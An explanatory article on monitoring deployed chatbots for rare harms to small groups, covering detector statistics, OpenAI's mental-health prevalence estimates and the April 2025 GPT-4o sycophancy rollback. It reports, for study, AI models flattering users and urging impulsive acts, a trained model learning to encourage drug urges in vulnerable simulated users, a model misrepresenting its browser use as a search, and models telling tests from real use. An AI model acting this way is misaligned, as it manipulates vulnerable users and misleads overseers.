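# Monitoring deployed chatbots for rare and unforeseen harms to small groups of users

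## What is monitoring of a deployed chatbot, and what harms is it for?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which have learned from huge amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of whatever a user types. Developers test chatbots before release. Monitoring is the measurement done afterwards, while people use the chatbot for their own purposes.

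*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the post-deployment period as the time after a system goes into at least partial working operation. It defines monitoring as any measurement in that period, continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation and plain data collection. A trial release to a few thousand people therefore counts as deployment, and rerunning an old test every month counts as monitoring. The definition covers the system and the components it directly interacts with, but not economy-wide questions such as how many people have taken up AI.

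If a chatbot with 500 million users seriously harms one in 10,000 of them, it harms 50,000 people, but they are such a small share of users that the average satisfaction score will hardly move. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the moral problem with an imaginary companion chatbot that comforts millions of people and harms a handful. Ethical theories disagree about how to weigh the comfort against the harm, but under any of them the builder first has to find out that some users are being harmed, and how badly.

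### One conversation, from message to log

Suppose a 16-year-old types a question about skipping meals into ChatGPT. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects the message along with the user's IP address, browser, device, and country, the time of the request, and any feedback the user submits on a reply. The account holds a name and a date of birth, and OpenAI may also estimate the user's age. At this point, only software has handled the message.

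The model then writes a reply, and automatic checks run on the exchange. In an early design that Dinan and colleagues describe, a program checked both the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply, and if either looked offensive, the user got a stock answer instead. Current services use several layers of safeguards. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* lists written policies, influence on the model's training, tests for harmful output, real-time enforcement, and a search for new kinds of misuse. According to *Safeguarding Claude*, on the trade site C# Corner, automatic detectors work alongside human reviewers, and the company can change the model's instructions mid-conversation, block a reply, or warn or close an account. Much of this system exists to stop users who want something harmful from the model. It can also be used to detect harm to the user, but that requires different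 categories.

Next the exchange goes into the log, the stored record of the conversation and its technical details. The user can reread it. OpenAI states on a help page that a limited number of its staff and contractors may open a conversation for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve the model unless the user has opted out. The company records each access. The list does not include searching for unknown harms, though improving the model could cover some of that work, and the privacy policy separately allows research on data that no longer identify anyone. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can manage some settings and receive an alert if OpenAI detects a serious safety concern. The administrator of a workplace account can access the content itself.

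Logs also have gaps. OpenAI removes a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it and keeps "temporary" chats for at most 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal reasons. An analyst trying to follow a harm across several months may find that the earliest chats are gone.

Monitoring is more complicated when one company builds the chatbot and rents the model from another, because the model's maker may not know who is typing. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* lets the renting company choose whether to pass on user IDs, and asks for them in hashed form, meaning scrambled into a code that hides the original. Without IDs, the model's maker may be unable to tell whether forty alarming messages came from forty people or from one. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) maps this chain for AI products generally and finds that the firms hosting models, the firms building applications, the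 users and the people affected each hold different information.

Some conversations are analysed again later. *MATRI* (2026), a paper on a multilingual assistant for maternal health, describes a weekly review in which reviewers filtered conversations, removed duplicates, and set aside greetings and thank-yous. They checked the rest for missed emergencies, needless alarms, wrong calculations and replies that ignored what the user had said earlier. A service the size of ChatGPT cannot do this by hand, so large builders use software to summarise or group conversations before a person looks at anything.

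### Detectors and their errors

The automatic checks are mostly classifiers, which are programs that sort messages or conversations into categories, such as "possible sign of self-harm" and "none", much as a spam filter sorts mail. An AI judge is a general-purpose language model that does a similar job by assessing a conversation against written criteria. A small classifier usually takes less computing power to run on every message, while a judge can apply a new criterion as soon as someone writes it down.

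Both make mistakes, which can be described using measures such as recall and specificity. Suppose a chatbot has one million conversations in a week, and in 1,000 of them the user really does talk about self-harm. The prevalence is then 0.1% of conversations. Prevalence can also be measured by user, so that someone who returns to the subject in fifty conversations counts once rather than fifty times. (OpenAI has published prevalence figures for both users and messages.) If a classifier flags 900 of the 1,000 real cases, its recall is 90%. If it correctly leaves 99% of the harmless conversations unflagged, its specificity is 99%.

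This classifier wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless conversations, which is 9,990 false alarms. Reviewers therefore receive 10,890 flagged conversations, of which 900 actually involve self-harm. The precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 8%. It is this low because self-harm is rare in these conversations. If self-harm came up in a tenth of all conversations, the same classifier would have a precision of about 91%.

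Dinan and colleagues found a trade-off between recall and precision when they compared three ways of spotting unsafe messages on 500 examples. A list of offensive words had the highest precision and the lowest recall. A trained safety classifier had the highest recall and the lowest precision; in their tests, it flagged a chatbot's remark that it preferred whiskey to wine. They advised favouring recall when the aim is to stop a chatbot producing something inappropriate, and precision when the aim is to identify abusive users, because a false alarm there wrongly accuses someone. Both recall and precision matter in monitoring for harm to users, because a missed case may be a person in trouble and a false alarm may put a stranger's private conversation in front of a reviewer.

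A count of harms also needs a denominator, called exposure, which is the number of people who could have been harmed or of conversations in which harm could have occurred. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses only conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm as its denominator. It then considers in how many of these, per calendar year, the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. Public incident reports supply at best the numerator, and not reliably. A language model searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, and found 12 matches for 2025, with an assessed harm count between 10,014 and 110,025. Removing duplicates and general stories about how chatbots tend to behave left three cases and a harm count of four.

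*Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a paper from November 2026, proposes detectors that analyze only the chatbot's replies, not what users write, partly to protect privacy. It cautions that a detection is not evidence that any individual came to harm. Even if a detector correctly flags a bad reply sent to a thousand people, most of them may be unharmed.

### Which groups, and which harms

Some small groups, such as teenagers, have a trait that the builder could have named at release. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a statistical model for tracking AI risks over time, gives another example. A chatbot advertised as multilingual may do poorly in Bodo or Sindhi, two South Asian languages, if its training and testing contained too little of them. Sindhi has tens of millions of speakers, so "small" here refers to a share of the chatbot's users. A reply that is harmless for most people can be wrong for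 such a group. Dinan and colleagues give the case of ALANA, a social chatbot that read out a news article saying Santa Claus was dead, which is harmless to an adult but unsuitable for a five-year-old.

In principle, the builder can compare its results across groups like these, but it may not have a record of which users have the trait. OpenAI collects users' dates of birth and countries, but states in its policy that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users.

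Other groups can be identified only after the harm occurs. For example, a few thousand users of all ages and in many countries might each come to believe, with the chatbot's steady agreement, that they have made a discovery the authorities are hiding. Beforehand, nothing in their accounts would have distinguished them from other users who like to talk about science or politics. The chatbot's builders could not have compared this group with other users in advance, because its members have only the delusion in common.

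Harms also differ in timing. Some can arise from a single reply, and a reviewer may be able to identify them from that exchange alone. In a 2018 experiment by Bickmore and colleagues, which Dinan and colleagues recount, a participant told Apple's voice assistant Siri about taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks would be all right that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., which the participant took to mean that drinking until then was fine. The researchers rated the potential harm as death.

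Other harms build up over time. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes two reported suicides of users who had talked intensively with companion chatbots for weeks or months. The reports do not establish that the chatbots caused the deaths. The paper also describes a support chatbot for people with eating disorders that was withdrawn after users reported that it repeatedly advised them to lose weight, restrict calories and weigh themselves often. One such tip would look ordinary in most conversations, but repeating it to people with eating disorders is alarming.

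*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that detectors built for crises fire late. By then, the chatbot may already have deepened a user's reliance on it, reinforced a one-sided view of events or displaced other sources of support. The paper argues that relationships with chatbots can develop this way but does not measure how often they do. Its argument implies that a detector that examines messages one at a time may have nothing to find until the crisis message arrives.

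The last distinction is between known and unforeseen harms. A harm is unforeseen if the builder had no category, test or detector for it at release. The builder has to notice such a harm before counting how often it occurs. The weekly review in *MATRI* was meant to discover recurring failures. It was not used to estimate an overall safety rate, and its procedure changed as new failures turned up. An unforeseen harm becomes a known one once somebody has named it and written a test for it.

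### An older idea with young methods

Software engineers monitored their programs after release long before chatbots became popular. Rao and colleagues note that automated quality checks throughout a program's life were becoming common practice by 2008. In research on dialogue systems, the ethical discussion that led towards monitoring was under way by 2019, when Ruane, Birhane and Ventresque discussed the technology's social and ethical issues in *Conversational AI*. Dinan and colleagues cite them on the need to make clear to users that they are talking to a machine. In *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues*, Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues (2021) built a prototype that checked customer-service chats against a company's code of conduct, whether a person or a program was answering.

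In 2021, Dinan and colleagues proposed a framework for researchers deciding whether and how to release a chatbot, along with tests to run before release. They warned that the tests could reveal particular errors but could not prove that there were none. Because learning systems can cause harms nobody foresaw, they also recommended a reliable way for users to report problems, such as a form, and a plan for using the reports to improve the next version. In 2024, Stein and Dunlop compared AI with medicines, whose effects on the population the US Food and Drug Administration continues to monitor after approval. Reporting AI incidents was voluntary at the time, but it is now legally required in some cases.

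Stevie Bergman co-wrote both the 2021 framework and the 2026 NIST document. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, some of which are much more relevant than others to harm to small groups of users.

| Category | What it measures | Bearing on harm to small groups |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Direct: an update may worsen replies in one language only |
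| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Indirect: scattered logs make patterns harder to find |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Central |
| Security | Weakness to attack and misuse | Mostly a separate subject |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Where a law requires monitoring or reports |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects on people | Partial: whether some groups suffer more than others |

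The document's evidence consists of views collected from 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. The workshops included 33 specialists from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. Two reviewers sorted statements from the papers and workshops into themes. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. This is good evidence of what practitioners felt they lacked in mid-2025, but it doesn't show whether any particular method works.

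Rao and colleagues call best practices, validated methods and shared terminology for monitoring "nascent". Human factors, the category that matters most here, drew the widest range of complaints. It also took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign of neglect. Workshop participants wanted to know who was using a system, such as children or doctors, without collecting anything that identified them. They expected only unhappy users to answer pop-up surveys, and they worried that reading logs to check a system's reliability would invade users' privacy. Several of the papers described a more basic problem, a shortage of conversations that people have already labelled correctly. Without those labels, a builder cannot calculate the precision or recall of its detectors.

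## Why does testing before release miss harms to small groups?

If a harm occurs in 1% of a small group's conversations, and the group accounts for 0.1% of all conversations, the harm occurs in one conversation in 100,000. A developer who tests the chatbot on 10,000 typical conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing the harm at all. After release, a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 cases daily.

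A developer who finds no cases of a harm in testing can still estimate an upper limit on its rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So a developer who sees no cases in n trials can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for n above 30. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations.

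By this rule, 10,000 clean conversations show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the rate in the example. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean conversations. That figure holds only if the conversations are a random sample of real use and the developer recognises every case. If the detector catches only half of the cases, the number doubles to 600,000.

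*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. OpenAI ran one of the largest tests, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). It took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Across four releases, it analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

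Rare harms could also go undetected. An audit of about 700,000 live conversations looked for new kinds of misbehaviour after the release of GPT-5.4. It was assumed to catch any type that appeared at least ten times, which put its detection limit at about 3 in 100,000. A harm with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would appear about seven times on average in a sample that size, and would have roughly a one-in-six chance of appearing at least ten times. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

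### Testers look for what they have thought of

Testing more conversations helps only if a person or program recognises the harm in them. For a conventional test, a person has to think of both the prompts and a description of a bad reply. With GPT-5.1, ChatGPT started using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, and OpenAI had no category for this at the time. Williams and colleagues later found that an automated, open-ended audit of simulated conversations would have exposed the behaviour before release. This is encouraging, but it is a single case of a fairly common fault, and they describe it as limited evidence of what such an audit can catch.

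Testers can miss even a known problem if they pick the wrong prompts. OpenAI keeps a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both had a failure rate of zero on the prompts about extremism. But in live use, extremist replies rose from 0.8 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4.

Test prompts are also often recognisable as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real conversations, it classified as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each type of conventional test, but only about 5% of the real conversations. A chatbot that behaves better when it recognises a test will get results that are too favourable.

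### A good average can hide a bad result

Before a full release, developers often run an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with users who keep the old one. Suppose the new version raises satisfaction from 80% to 82% for 99.9% of users but lowers it from 80% to zero for the other 0.1%. Overall satisfaction still rises to 81.9%, so the developer concludes that the new version is a success.

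Testing can also miss harms to small groups when testers rate answers with an average user in mind. Advice to put spare cash towards a loan may be sound for someone with savings but dangerous for someone who needs the money for rent. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money. An AI judge rated the safety of each answer on a scale from 1 to 7. When it had no information about the user, it rated the answers at about 5, or "safe". When the researchers gave it profiles of highly vulnerable users, who had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness, it rated the same answers at about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability, the score stayed at 5 or rose to 6.

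Real users may mention their circumstances and get better advice as a result. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding up to five facts about the user to each question. Scores for the most vulnerable group rose to almost 4, but a gap of about one point remained. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, because the profiles were hypothetical and nobody checked the judge's scores against those of human experts.

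Satisfaction ratings can also miss harm because the harmed users may be the satisfied ones. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs, and some gave it good ratings for encouraging those urges. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and encouraged them, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The trained models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that training on ratings can produce this pattern, but not whether any commercial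 chatbot has it.

### Real users have histories

Many tests, including *Safe for Whom?*, consist of one question and one reply. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) adds cases in which the warning signs are in one conversation and the dangerous request is in another, so a tester who looked at only the second might see nothing wrong.

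Replaying real conversations brings in some of this history, but only with the old model, so users have had no chance to become attached to the new one. In the simulation for GPT-5.4, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted that 10.6 replies per 100,000 would encourage unhealthy emotional reliance, but the live rate was 32.1. The missing months of conversation may not explain this gap. The team attributes most of its largest errors to technical differences between the simulation and the live service, and simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early trials.

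Circumstances also change after release. Typical rates of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's adjustments to the live service may explain some of this.

The amount of use also matters. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included a month-long study of 981 people. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may result from loneliness as well as cause it, but in either case a tester who spends an hour with a chatbot does not represent these users well.

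### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

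OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

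*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper about another chatbot in public use, reports one way ratings can have this effect. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them a good night, so a program that learned to predict thumbs-ups learned to favour flattery.

OpenAI's checks before launch gave conflicting results:

| Check | Result for the April update |
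|---|---|
| Offline tests, run on stored prompts without live users | Generally looked good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions by expert testers | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The A/B test used overall measures such as ratings and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's replies and were more likely to come back daily.

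The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy. Either way, the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against favourable numbers. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

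The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend, staff watched early usage and feedback while users complained publicly about the flattery. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

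OpenAI caught this fault quickly because almost anyone could see it. Rarer and more serious harms were harder to see, and some had started earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March the company's leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

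The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases do not show how common such crises are or how far the chatbot caused each one. The rollback did not remove the underlying problem either. OpenAI restored a version from late March, one of those that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. It did not go back further because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

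### What targeted tests can find

Testing can find a rare harm with relatively few conversations once somebody suspects it. In the example at the start of this section, the harm occurs in 1% of the group's own conversations. A tester who suspects it can write 300 realistic conversations from that group's point of view and have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. A tester using typical conversations would need 300,000 for the same chance.

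OpenAI's later tests for emotional dependence show how much this concentration helps. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of replies meeting the company's standard rose from 50% to 97% after an update. When half the replies fail, a few dozen conversations are enough to reveal the problem. Testers can also include long histories in their test conversations. For its 2026 work on context, OpenAI wrote conversations in which the danger became clear only gradually. It reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, but did not publish the starting rate.

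Statistical methods can reduce the number of trials further. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely a given prompt is to draw a harmful reply. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe variant, collect replies from it, and weight each reply to correct for how much the alteration changed that reply's probability. With 500 replies, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The same number of replies from the unaltered model would have only about a 5% chance of including even one failure that rare.

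Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a large one. For each prompt, they estimate p, the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest prompts, the score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Those forecasts concerned instructions for making dangerous substances, so the method may not be as accurate for harms such as emotional dependence.

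All of these methods require somebody to define the bad reply in advance, so rarity is mainly an obstacle to finding harms that nobody suspected. Sycophancy was already a known risk. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time before the April update. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, had found as early as 2020 that its technology sometimes answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some of the harm to users "was foreseen".

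Companies weigh even known risks against other priorities. Researchers on the study of heavy users suggested that ChatGPT should prompt people to take a break during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI set the idea aside until reports of severe effects emerged months later. After the April rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, and it committed to blocking a launch over testers' qualitative concerns even when the A/B results look good.

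## How can a known but rare harm be counted?

Once a builder can describe a harm, it can look for cases in live conversations and count them. Epidemiologists do much the same when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The builder writes a definition, creates a classifier that applies it, and asks experts to label a sample of conversations. It uses the labels to set the classifier's threshold and measure the classifier's errors, then runs the classifier on live conversations and corrects the count for those errors. When the harm is rare, a seemingly negligible error in one of these steps can double the final count.

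### Definition, labels and threshold

A builder that wants to count users who show signs of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, has to define how much evidence is enough. A user who writes that people are following him may be delusional, but he may also be drafting a thriller or have a real stalker. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the detailed guides, or "taxonomies", that the company writes to set such definitions. Its mental health guide covers psychosis and mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy, along with weaker signals such as an isolated delusion. Including the weaker signals would make the count higher, possibly much higher.

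Experts then apply the definition to a sample. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI with its October 2025 update, some of them by rating the chatbot's replies. Depending on the subject, the raters agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If they had labelled half the replies undesirable at random, two raters would have agreed half the time by chance. On that assumption, their actual agreement was about 42% to 54% of the way from chance to perfect, and OpenAI calls their reliability "fair". These figures cover only the chatbot's replies. A prevalence estimate depends on judging whether a user shows signs of psychosis, and OpenAI does not report in its post how often clinicians agree on that.

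Most classifiers produce a score and raise a flag when it reaches a threshold. In *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of delusion-linked behaviour in chatbots by Jared Moore and colleagues, an AI judge gives a score from 0 to 10 and a cutoff turns it into a yes or a no. Lowering the threshold raises recall but lowers precision. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to raise recall, but it does not publish the recall, specificity or thresholds of its classifiers.

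### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

OpenAI published three estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress or dependence. The table's last column assumes 800 million weekly users, a figure from the company's chief executive that Irina Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) quotes alongside the percentages.

| What the messages show | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
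|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Signs of suicidal thinking | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can appear in several rows, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. In the row on suicide, the user figure covers only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes hints, so readers can't convert one into the other. The figures in the first row are more comparable. If users with signs of psychosis or mania send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows those signs. The estimates cover a single week. The total for a year would be larger,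 but how much larger depends on how often the same people reappear.

None of these figures is a count of people whom ChatGPT harmed. People have psychotic episodes without chatbots, and someone in the middle of one may get a sensible reply. The figures are closer to a measure of exposure. To get from there to a count of bad replies, a reader would need to know how often ChatGPT answers these users badly. OpenAI published only how much that rate had fallen:

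| Subject | Fall in undesired replies in live use, compared with the August version of GPT-5 | Fall in undesired replies to difficult prompts, compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Acceptable replies in an automated test, August version and new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
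| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The live figures are hard to interpret without a starting rate. A 65% cut could mean that the share of these replies that were bad fell from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%, and twenty times as many people would still be getting bad replies in the first case. The automated test has starting rates, but OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the error rates do not describe ordinary use. OpenAI explains in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, the safety document released with the model, that language models grade the replies in such tests.

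The company warned that its prevalence estimates might "change materially" as its definitions, methods and users changed, and that later figures might not be comparable. Raicu quotes Steven Adler, who led safety research projects at OpenAI until late 2024, as warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

Outside tests have since supported OpenAI's claim that its models had improved. In August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of models from several companies. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. These simulations can't confirm the 65% or the 80%, because those figures come from live traffic.

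### Newer figures

ChatGPT has since grown to more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 (OpenAI, *An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026) and more than one billion in September (OpenAI, *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). If the October 2025 shares still held, at least 700,000 people a week would now show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is a big assumption, because neither the February update nor OpenAI's May 2026 post on context in sensitive conversations gave a new estimate of prevalence.

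OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports on the rate of undesired replies during A/B tests with live users. The measurements had "wide error bars" because such replies are extremely rare and the tests were relatively small.

A made-up example shows how wide the error bars can be. Suppose one million people use the old version of a chatbot and another million use the new one. About 700 people in each group will show signs of psychosis or mania. If each version answers 5% of them badly, that is 35 people per group. A difference of up to about 16 between the groups could easily be due to chance, so the new version would have to be nearly 50% better or worse before the builder could be confident of any change.

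The live measurements also differed from the results of OpenAI's prepared tests. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor in the prepared tests but better in live use, and the live result had high statistical confidence. The tests typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models, so they measure something close to the worst case. A model could plausibly do worse in such conversations while improving in the rest.

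OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives an absolute rate, though for a different harm. Using the simulation method that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues described, the company estimated that, before its other safeguards act, about 0.056% of conversation turns with GPT-5.5, or one in 1,800, might break its harassment policy. OpenAI called the method experimental and wrote that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased.

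### Why most flags are false

If OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania is exactly right, 560,000 of 800 million weekly users show the signs. A classifier with 90% recall would flag 504,000 of them. If its specificity is 99%, it would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 799.4 million users, about 8.0 million people. Its precision would then be about 6%, slightly lower than the 8% in the earlier self-harm example because the signs are rarer.

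Better recall would barely improve precision. If the classifier caught every real case, precision would rise only to about 6.5%, because there would still be 8.0 million false alarms. Higher specificity would improve precision far more. At 99.9% specificity, there would be about 800,000 false alarms and precision would be 39%. At 99.99%, precision would reach 86%.

At one minute per user, checking 8.5 million flags a week by hand would occupy about 3,500 full-time reviewers. But a builder that only wants a total doesn't have to know which flags are false, as long as it knows how many false ones to expect.

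### Correcting the count

Let p be the true prevalence, r the recall and s the specificity. The share of users whom the classifier flags, f, consists of the real cases that it catches plus the harmless users whom it flags by mistake:

f = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − s)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (f + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

In the example, the classifier flags 1.0623% of users. The formula gives a prevalence of (0.010623 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), which is 0.000623 / 0.89, or 0.07%. A builder that reported the uncorrected figure would overstate the prevalence by a factor of about fifteen.

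This works only if the builder knows the specificity almost exactly. If the specificity is really 98.95% and the builder believes it is 99%, the classifier flags about 1.11% of users and the corrected estimate is about 0.13%, nearly double the truth. If the specificity is 99.05%, the estimate falls to 0.014%. At 99.1%, the formula gives a negative number of users. The numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a tiny error in either can make the estimate badly wrong.

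Measuring specificity to within 0.05 percentage points requires a random sample of about 150,000 unharmed users, all correctly labelled. Even then, specificity may change over time. For example, a popular film about a conspiracy could prompt thousands of people to write things that look like paranoia.

A more reliable method is to measure precision directly. Experts label 1,000 flagged users chosen at random and find about 59 real cases, give or take 15. Applying that share to all 8.5 million flags gives about 504,000 real cases, plus or minus roughly 25%. Dividing by the recall of 90% adds the cases the classifier missed and brings the total back to 560,000. The builder no longer needs to know the specificity but still needs to know the recall, and somebody has to read the conversations of 1,000 people, most of whom the classifier flagged by mistake.

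### Cases the classifier misses

Recall is hard to measure because the missed cases are scattered among people whom nobody has a reason to check. In the example, 56,000 of the 791.5 million unflagged users are missed cases, or about one in 14,000. If experts check 10,000 unflagged users at random, they will find 0.7 missed cases on average, and about half the time they will find none. To find 100, they would have to check about 1.4 million users.

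Builders can instead measure recall on conversations that experts have written or picked out as real cases. These are likely to be clearer than most cases, so this method may overestimate recall.

Stratified sampling is a partial remedy. The builder divides the unflagged users into bands by classifier score, checks more people in the bands where misses are likely, and weights each finding by the number of users it represents. Suppose the top 1% of unflagged users, about 7.9 million people who scored just below the threshold, include 80% of the misses. About one in 177 people in this band would then be a missed case, so 5,000 checks should find about 28. Each finding represents about 1,600 people, which gives an estimate of roughly 45,000 misses in the band.

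Another 5,000 expert checks among the other 784 million users would probably find no cases. By the rule of three, that result would be compatible with up to about 470,000 missed cases, nearly as many as the classifier caught. After 10,000 expert checks, the builder would know only that the classifier's recall was between about 50% and 92%.

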